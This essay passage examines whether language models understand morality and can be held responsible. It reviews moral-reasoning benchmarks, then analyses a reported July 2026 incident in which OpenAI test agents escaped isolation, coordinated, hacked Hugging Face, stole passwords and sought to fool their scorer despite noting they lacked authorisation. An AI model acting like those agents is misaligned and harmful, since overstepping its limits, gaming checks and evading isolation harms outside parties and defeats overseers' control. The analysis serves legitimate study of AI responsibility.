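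No model met these and the other requirements in all three scenarios. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an option by as much as 99 percentage points. Chance cannot explain a change of that size, because the standard error for 100 runs is at most 5 percentage points. The model nearly always chose the option under one wording and hardly ever under another, so it was not simply undecided between two defensible options.

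Sensitivity to phrasing matters for responsibility as well as safety, because Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. If a model's decision to intervene depends on phrasing, the model is like the nurse who would put the diary down only if it had a green cover. Wording influences people's moral judgements too, and Libert's team did not use a human baseline, so their results do not show how much worse the models are than people. The 99-point shift is the largest they found, and a typical shift may be much smaller.

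### Finding the facts that matter

The study by Kilov and colleagues does include a human comparison. They divided moral competence into five tasks:

1. identify the morally relevant features of a situation;
2. decide how important each one is;
3. explain why each one matters;
4. combine these reasons into an overall verdict;
5. identify further information that might affect the verdict.

The researchers gave the tasks to GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, and to people without training in philosophy. The first experiment used 12 short cases from earlier research. The researchers chose the best human response to each case, and 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the people on any of the tasks. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek and Claude were significantly better than the people at identifying the relevant features.

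The differences were modest. The analysis gives each model a score, *β*, on a scale where the human responses score 0, and the probability that a rater prefers the model's response to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*)).

GPT-4o's score for identifying features was 0.33, the highest of any model, so raters would prefer its response about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant facts added around the relevant ones. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek now did significantly worse than the people at identifying what mattered. Claude's score was −0.35, which means raters would prefer its response about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. The other three models did about as well as the people on both tasks, and no model differed significantly from the people in explaining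 why features mattered or in reaching a verdict.

A nurse would be of limited use on a ward if she had to be told that the diary is private before she could say what is wrong with reading it. The result also resembles Joseph Newman's account of psychopathic prisoners, because in both cases someone else may have to point out the relevant fact first.

But the cases in the second experiment were new as well as cluttered with irrelevant detail, so the models may have done better in the first experiment because they had seen its cases in training. That would also be a reason to doubt the earlier results, but it would not show that models have particular trouble with irrelevant detail. The second experiment also used different raters, mostly from Britain instead of North America.

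The raters also judged professional philosophers no better than anyone else on any of the tasks. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the raters could not recognise such skill, in which case their judgements are also poor evidence about the models.

### Mature reasons and doubtful choices

Another way to test a model is to compare its stated reasons with its decisions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models: four versions of Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3, and Ministral 8B. Other language models then used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning to classify more than 600 responses.

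Kasat and colleagues found that 86% of the responses were in the two highest of six stages, in which people appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights. According to the paper, only about 20% of human adults reason at these stages, while about half are at stage 4, where they appeal to law and social order. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism" because they think training has taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally produces such talk.

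High scores are weak evidence for this, because a machine that learned ethics from books need not pass through the stages of a human childhood. Kasat's team also finds it suspicious that each model stayed at much the same stage in every dilemma. But someone can give the same kind of reason for every verdict and still pay close attention to the facts. Clara might appeal to consent and privacy whether the case involved a diary, a phone or a medical record, and still reach a different verdict in each.

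The evidence that training caused the high scores is also mixed. The paper uses Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, as a partial control and says it scored lower than its general-purpose counterparts. But in the paper's results, the coding model averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size, averaged 5.00.

The finding about choices is more relevant to understanding. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. If a model argued that the patient should decide who reads her diary and then advised the nurse to read it anyway, it would fail to exercise the third of Hills's abilities, which is drawing a verdict from its own reason.

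The mismatches were probably not this serious, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. In the dilemma about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, someone might favour stealing it because life matters more than property or because the man's family would think badly of him if he didn't, so the choice alone does not reveal the stage. A more convincing test would ask people who had not seen a model's decision to read its reasons and say which decision they supported. The researchers accept that behaviour cannot settle whether the models' reasoning is genuine.

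### A more favourable reading

Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that such pessimistic conclusions go beyond the evidence. Lazar also worked on the study with buried facts, so he takes the worries it raised seriously, but he and Zhu think a well-known test has made models look worse than they are.

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a test of how models reason about moral problems, whereas most tests concentrate on outcomes. For each dilemma, a philosopher wrote a rubric listing the points that a good analysis should cover. A model writes an analysis, and another model checks it against the rubric. Leading models typically earned only 60–75% of the available marks.

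Zhu and Lazar object that the tasks differed: the philosophers wrote rubrics listing every relevant consideration, while the models wrote answers, which can be good without mentioning them all. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics captured 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, compared with 88.0% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same models had scored between 68% and 72% when they wrote ordinary analyses.

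Four much smaller models also did well. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, Mistral 7B 85.7%, Qwen 2.5 7B 83.1% and LLaMA 3.2 3B 81.2%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify what matters morally but are worse at organising it into an analysis, a task on which these four had scored between 53% and 59%. The small models came out before MoReBench, so they cannot have memorised its rubrics, which counts in favour of this reading.

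But Mistral 7B did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is suspicious. Perhaps a general rubric is easy to write. A list of questions about who is affected, what they have agreed to and what the alternatives are would match something in nearly any philosopher's rubric. Bruno could memorize such a list and still not know what to say when the patient with bandaged eyes asks the nurse to read her diary aloud.

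Models also listed many points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics from 11 models with the human ones for 100 dilemmas, which they chose because the human rubrics seemed to include the most points that the models' rubrics lacked. They found 5,748 points that only a model had included and 2,542 that only a human had. Much of the difference comes from what they call practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly. The numbers are much closer for consequences, for duties, rights and autonomy, and for the obligations of particular roles. In these three categories together, the models had 1,448 points of their own and the philosophers 1,330. This suggests that the models are about as good as the philosophers at listing moral considerations.

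Their last argument is about the wording of the philosophers' rubrics. MoReBench's instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as too specific and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the new versions. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. The models included Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B as well as larger ones from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and others.

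Models unsurprisingly score higher on more general criteria. In the diary example, a specific criterion might require an analysis to include the point that the patient's request removes the objection to reading her diary, whereas a general one might require only some discussion of consent. The specific criterion is the better test of understanding, even if it breaks the benchmark's rules. Another worry is that Zhu and Lazar also scored both of the models that revised the criteria.

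Even so, Zhu and Lazar give good reasons not to treat low scores on MoReBench as proof of poor reasoning. Nobody has marked philosophers' open-ended analyses against one another's rubrics, so a score of 70% might be better than most philosophers would get. They also limit their claim to explicit analysis of tidy dilemmas, and accept that it does not settle whether models reach their verdicts for the right reasons.

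Their results are easier to reconcile with the other studies if we distinguish having a capacity from using it. A model may be able to list the patient's consent among the things that matter, yet overlook it in a cluttered story or give it no weight when the wording changes. We would hesitate to say that a person with this problem lacked the capacity altogether, but we would also hesitate to trust her advice.

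### Tests of Hills's six abilities

Studies so far leave much of moral understanding untested. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 33 asked for justifications. Only one required models to extract the morally relevant facts from raw information, and three tested whether models could identify when they needed more information.

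None of the experiments described above was designed to test Hills's account, but most of the abilities she describes have a rough counterpart in them. In the table, *p* is again a true verdict and *q* the reason for it, while *p′* and *q′* are a similar but not identical verdict and reason.

| Ability | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow someone else's explanation of *p* | Attempts to steer a model towards a particular ethical outlook, in 13 of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed | Weak evidence, because a model can adopt an outlook without following the argument for it |
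| 2. Explain *p* in one's own words | Ratings of advice by Meincke and colleagues; the third task set by Kilov and colleagues | About as good as people's explanations, but possibly borrowed |
| 3. Conclude *p* from *q* | The fourth task set by Kilov and colleagues; the reasons and choices compared by Kasat and colleagues | Verdicts about as good as people's; a possible mismatch in some models |
| 4. Conclude *p′* from *q′* | The changes in wording and stakes made by Libert and colleagues | No model was consistent in all three scenarios |
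| 5. Given *p*, supply *q* | The rubrics studied by Zhu and Lazar | 81–89% of the philosophers' points, though nobody gave the models a verdict to explain |
| 6. Given *p′*, supply *q′* | The new, cluttered cases written by Kilov and colleagues | Three of six models worse than people at finding the relevant facts |

The results are worst for the fourth and sixth abilities, which distinguish Clara from Bruno. But the models' failures only loosely match Bruno's. Rewording a scenario does not call for a new verdict or a new reason, so a model that fails this test may have a more basic problem than he does. The results in the sixth row come from models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do better.

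A more direct test, for models as for prisoners with psychopathy, would be to change one fact in a case and ask for a new verdict and the reason for it. The experimenter could also ask a model the same question 100 times in several wordings, whereas a prisoner would remember his earlier answers.

### What produces the answer

Even a model that passed such a test might not reach its verdicts the way its explanations suggest. Kasat and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often did not reflect how the models had reached their answers. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model acted on the reason it gives. This does not show that models understand nothing, since people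 also give mistaken accounts of their own motives.

Looking inside a model might provide stronger evidence. Kasat's team describes a 2025 study in which Schacht and Lanquillon switched off parts of language models and identified clusters of artificial neurons specialised for different kinds of moral concern. Switching off a cluster can show whether it affects the output, which is more informative than finding that it is active when the model reads about harm. But this would not show that the model understands why harm matters, because a cluster that responds to the word "harm" might have the same effect as one that responds to somebody being hurt. To tell them apart, researchers could describe an injury without moral vocabulary and see whether switching off the same cluster changed the verdict.

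Training could also make a difference. Developers commonly train models by rewarding answers that people or other models approve of. If only the answer counts, Bruno and Clara earn the same reward for saying that the nurse may not read the diary. In 2025, An and Du instead rewarded models for how they reasoned about moral problems, and reported that the models improved on cases unlike those they were trained on.

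This improvement is what we would expect if Hills is right that people acquire understanding by practice, although a model could also learn which reasons its trainers like to hear. Such training might turn Bruno into Clara without turning her into David. To find out whether a model gives other people's interests any weight, it may be more useful to watch what it does when it has its own goal to pursue and nobody has asked for its moral opinion.

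## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran many copies of them as agents, which can carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. The agents had a goal to pursue and were not asked for moral judgments. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

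### What the agents wrote about the attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that the agents often knew they were doing something unintended. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. It checked between 10 and 30 of them for signs that the agents knew their actions were unintended. The agents often wrote that they were, and METR found none that took the attack to be part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the test's own server. Another wrote that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

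A few agents refused to join the attack or limited what they did. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join. But of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% took part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but it found none that tried to do so.

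To find out why agents joined, METR also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned getting access to the program that scored the test or information about it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents hoped to learn how to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded the models for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended.

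The evidence has limits. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and had no time to check its classification of motives carefully. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced it. The two reports are good evidence that many agents classed the attack as unauthorised, but they do not establish whether any agent understood why it was wrong.

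### Whose permission was missing

Many of the objections that the agents wrote down were about the scope of their task. These objections resemble the answer of a child who thinks hitting is wrong because the teacher forbids it. They would have disappeared if the user had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, even though the user had no right to authorise an attack on systems that belonged to Hugging Face. Anna, the nurse with the memorised list, would make the same mistake if she thought the hospital could permit her to read a patient's diary, whereas Clara would know that only the patient could permit it.

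One exchange comes closer to Clara's understanding. An agent that had found a way to send email from a hacked system considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent. One vetoed the plan because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The objection was reasonable, but the agent that made it appears to be the one that had found working Hugging Face passwords and posted them for the others to use. The understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require is hard to find in an agent that refuses to send someone a misleading email but is willing to use stolen passwords. People can be just as inconsistent, though, since a burglar may be proud of never lying to his victims.

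### Whether the attack is attributable to the models

Whether the attack shows something about an agent's character or values depends on which agent is meant. Each of the 700 agents was a separate run of a model, and agents that refused to take part may have used the same model as agents that joined. A single run may be too brief to have a character. The model is a better candidate because it has tendencies that appear across many runs.

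OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' versions have. We can still learn something about the models from the attack, and not just about the circumstances of the test, because some of these instructions are to stay within bounds. If a locksmith breaks into houses unless his employer reminds him not to, we learn something about his character. It doesn't matter that the models' tendency came from training, just as it doesn't matter that JoJo, the dictator's son, learned his cruelty from his father.

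The attack is therefore attributable to the research model in a thin sense. It shows that, in these conditions, the model prioritized passing the test over the claims of outsiders. It is less clear whether such a tendency amounts to a value, since Véliz would deny that a thing without feelings values anything.

Some agents also have something like an ordinary excuse. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. If it believed the sender was entitled to give permission, it made a mistake of fact, like the nurse who thinks a diary is the ward's logbook. But it had no good reason to believe this, and it did not check.

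### Demands and judgements

An engineer at Hugging Face might be angry and want the model to answer for the attack. The runs that carried it out have ended. A new run would have information about the attack only if someone provided it, and could then produce a fluent apology even if the apology meant nothing. By Watson's test, demanding an answer makes sense only if the model can recognise the demand as a claim on it.

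The vetoed email is some evidence that the models can do this, because an agent received an objection in words and acted on it, which a foul-mouthed parrot could not do. But another agent obeyed "GO" just as readily, so the agents may have been complying with whatever message came last rather than responding to the reasons in it. METR mentions that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate with other agents in some settings, which might explain why they were so compliant. An experimenter could test whether an agent responds to reasons by sending it a good objection and a bad one in equally confident words and seeing whether it treats them differently.

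Attributionists can blame the model even if it is not receptive to demands. Nerantzi (2025) explains in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* that, according to T. M. Scanlon, a person who cannot see why my injury counts against his act still judges that it doesn't. The agent that wrote "We should continue" went further, since it had noted an objection and set it aside. If that was a judgement, attributionists seem committed to blaming the model, just as they blame Erik, the psychopath who robs a shop for beer money.

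Attributionists could deny that the Hugging Face agents made a judgement. But the agents weighed the scope of the task, the risk of disqualification and the interests of other agents against one another, which makes them more sophisticated than Psychlops, the predator that Watson considers too simple for malice. Attributionists who want to exclude the agents have to say what else a judgement requires. Consciousness is the obvious answer, but they would then have to explain why it matters, given that they think responsibility depends on what an agent counts as a reason.

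### Amoral calculators

Nerantzi examines a comparison newspapers have made for years between AI systems and psychopaths. She means "subclinical" psychopaths, who lack remorse and empathy but are not especially impulsive, and who often do well in business. On her account, AI agents and these psychopaths are both "amoral calculators". They lack the emotions, such as guilt and compassion, that move other people to act well, but they are good at finding means to their ends. They can also imitate feelings they do not have. Nerantzi quotes Jack Abbott, a prisoner diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination".

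She distinguishes psychopaths from AI agents. Psychopaths are conscious and can suffer, whereas there is not enough evidence that any AI system is conscious or can feel anything. Psychopaths also govern themselves, while an AI agent acts to achieve goals that somebody else has set and that it cannot choose or reassess. So although both lack moral emotions, the reasons differ, because a psychopath belongs to a species that normally has such emotions and an AI agent has nothing that could produce them.

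Both sides of the comparison between psychopaths and AI need qualifying. Nerantzi's account of psychopaths relies partly on Blair's finding that they treat moral rules as conventions, which later studies largely failed to confirm. Her account of AI comes from a textbook tradition that defines an agent as a system that acts to achieve the best expected outcome. That definition fits a program that trades shares for profit quite well, but it fits language models less well because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people owe one another.

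Some of the Hugging Face agents wrote about fairness and altruism, though nobody had asked them to discuss ethics. One considered whether it would be unfair to keep a discovery from other agents that had their own deadlines. Many volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. A purely self-interested agent would have let others take the risk, and METR did not notice any agents doing this.

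The agents were not especially good at judging what would help them either. METR found that they often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. It could not have helped, because OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. Many of the agents had already worked out an answer that the scorer would have accepted.

One could still call the agents amoral. Some of their apparent generosity was calculated, as when one reasoned that its own prospects were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Their moral language might also only imitate human writing. But it sometimes changed what the agents did, leading a few to refuse and others to limit the damage. Overall, their behaviour looks more like group loyalty than psychopathy. They took trouble over their peers but gave little weight to the company they were attacking, much like a slave owner who sits up all night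 with a sick neighbour.

### Punishing psychopaths but not machines

Courts convict psychopaths, since insanity tests rarely excuse them, but most legal scholars reject criminal responsibility for AI agents. Nerantzi asks what follows if the reason for exempting AI agents is that they lack moral emotions. Someone who wants to excuse psychopaths could argue:

1. AI agents are not criminally responsible, because they lack moral emotions.
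2. Psychopaths lack moral emotions too.
3. Psychopaths are therefore not criminally responsible, and the law should stop convicting them.

The comparison with psychopaths can also be used to argue for convicting AI agents. The argument is that courts convict psychopaths, so the law does not require moral emotions, and a machine should not be exempt for lacking them. Nerantzi points out that this rules out only one reason for exemption. AI agents might still be exempt because they are not conscious, cannot suffer or do not govern themselves.

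The same point weakens the argument for excusing psychopaths, because its first premise picks out just one of the many things that machines lack. A test case would be a machine that could suffer and chose its own goals, but was as indifferent to other people as Erik is. If we would convict this machine, a lack of moral emotions was not our reason for exempting other machines. Consistency therefore does not require the law to change how it treats psychopaths or machines. It does create a problem for anyone who exempts AI agents *only* because they feel no guilt or compassion.

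Nerantzi mentions a possible further similarity between psychopaths and machines. In a 2016 study by Brislin and colleagues, people with psychopathic traits tolerated more pain, and this tolerance was associated with indifference to other people's pain. If punishing a machine is pointless because it can't suffer, she suggests, a psychopath's reduced ability to suffer might count in his favour. This argument seems weak, because prison is supposed to punish people by taking away their freedom, and a prisoner who tolerates pain well can still hate being locked up.

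Some legal scholars have argued that AI agents could be criminally responsible. Gabriel Hallevy separates criminal responsibility from moral agency, which would let the law treat an AI agent much as it treats a corporation. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue that criminal guilt consists in showing insufficient regard for interests the law protects, and that some AI systems might do the functional equivalent. By that standard, the agents that noted they had no authorisation and then carried on look guilty. But Abbott and Sarch do not think punishing AI systems would be desirable, even if it is possible.

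They seem right about this. The threat of prison can restrain Erik. The Hugging Face agents also responded to a threat, disqualification by the scorer, but they did so by looking for ways to falsify their transcripts. A corporation can pay a fine out of its own money, which gives its managers and shareholders a reason to prevent the next offence. An AI agent has no money, so its developer would have to pay, and a court could get the same result by fining the developer. OpenAI quarantined the research model, which protects the public without requiring a verdict on whether the model was to blame.

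### The responsibility gap

If the model is not responsible, perhaps nobody is. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". Normally, the maker or user of a machine is responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its makers did not program and could not predict. Matthias argued that it is unjust to hold people responsible for behaviour they cannot control, and that nobody has enough control over learning machines.

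Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon chooses its own targets and kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not foresee this choice, and the officer who sent the weapon into battle did not make it. The weapon made the choice, but Sparrow thought punishing it made no sense because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

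People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot predict exactly what will happen. The owner of an aggressive dog does not know whom it will bite, but he is to blame if he leaves the gate open. A developer that runs an agent without knowing whether it can respond to moral reasons is in a similar position, so doubts about the agent's understanding add to the developer's responsibility. An employer can usually trust an adult employee not to burgle the office next door, because she can see for herself why she shouldn't. A developer without good grounds for such trust in its agent has to rely on access controls, supervision and the ability to stop the agent quickly.

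The facts of the Hugging Face case favour this reply. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI also had warnings and failed to act on several of them, according to the summary of the company's report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI fixed the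 weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later.

In its defence, OpenAI describes the attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and the leaders who handled the problem in early July did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another. But OpenAI did not need to predict this particular attack; it was enough to know that agents in this test had already got round its barriers once.

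Individuals are harder to blame because different people in the company knew different things. The team that saw the message board in May may not have had the authority to stop anything, while the leaders who had the authority did not know about the board. Gideon Rosen's strict view allows blame only if someone acted against her own better judgement, and the published reports do not show that anyone did. William FitzPatrick's standard is easier to meet because it depends only on what the leaders could reasonably have been expected to find out.

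Even if OpenAI is fully responsible for its carelessness, that may not justify the kind of anger the engineer at Hugging Face might feel. She may be angry that somebody deliberately broke into her company's systems, but no human being did that, and carelessness warrants a different sort of anger. In a future case, a developer might take every reasonable precaution and still lose control of its agents. Nobody would then be to blame, as with some accidents, though the law could still require the developer to pay for the damage.

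### Who has answered for it

On 21 July, OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' part in the attack. In August it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed. It also promised tighter isolation, more monitoring and training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. The company accepted responsibility in the ordinary sense by explaining what it had done wrong and promising to change, but it did not accept legal liability.

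Several lawsuits followed. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports that a non-profit organisation sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. The organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that developers cannot escape the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it" (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026). Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the court to stop them from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

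California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has tested these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California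 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

Criminal charges would face a further difficulty, because no person at OpenAI seems to have intended to access a computer without authorisation. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, if it deliberately disabled safeguards while leaving a connection to outside networks. But the act's provision on recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court either that the agents' intentions count as the company's or that recklessness about what the agents might do is enough.
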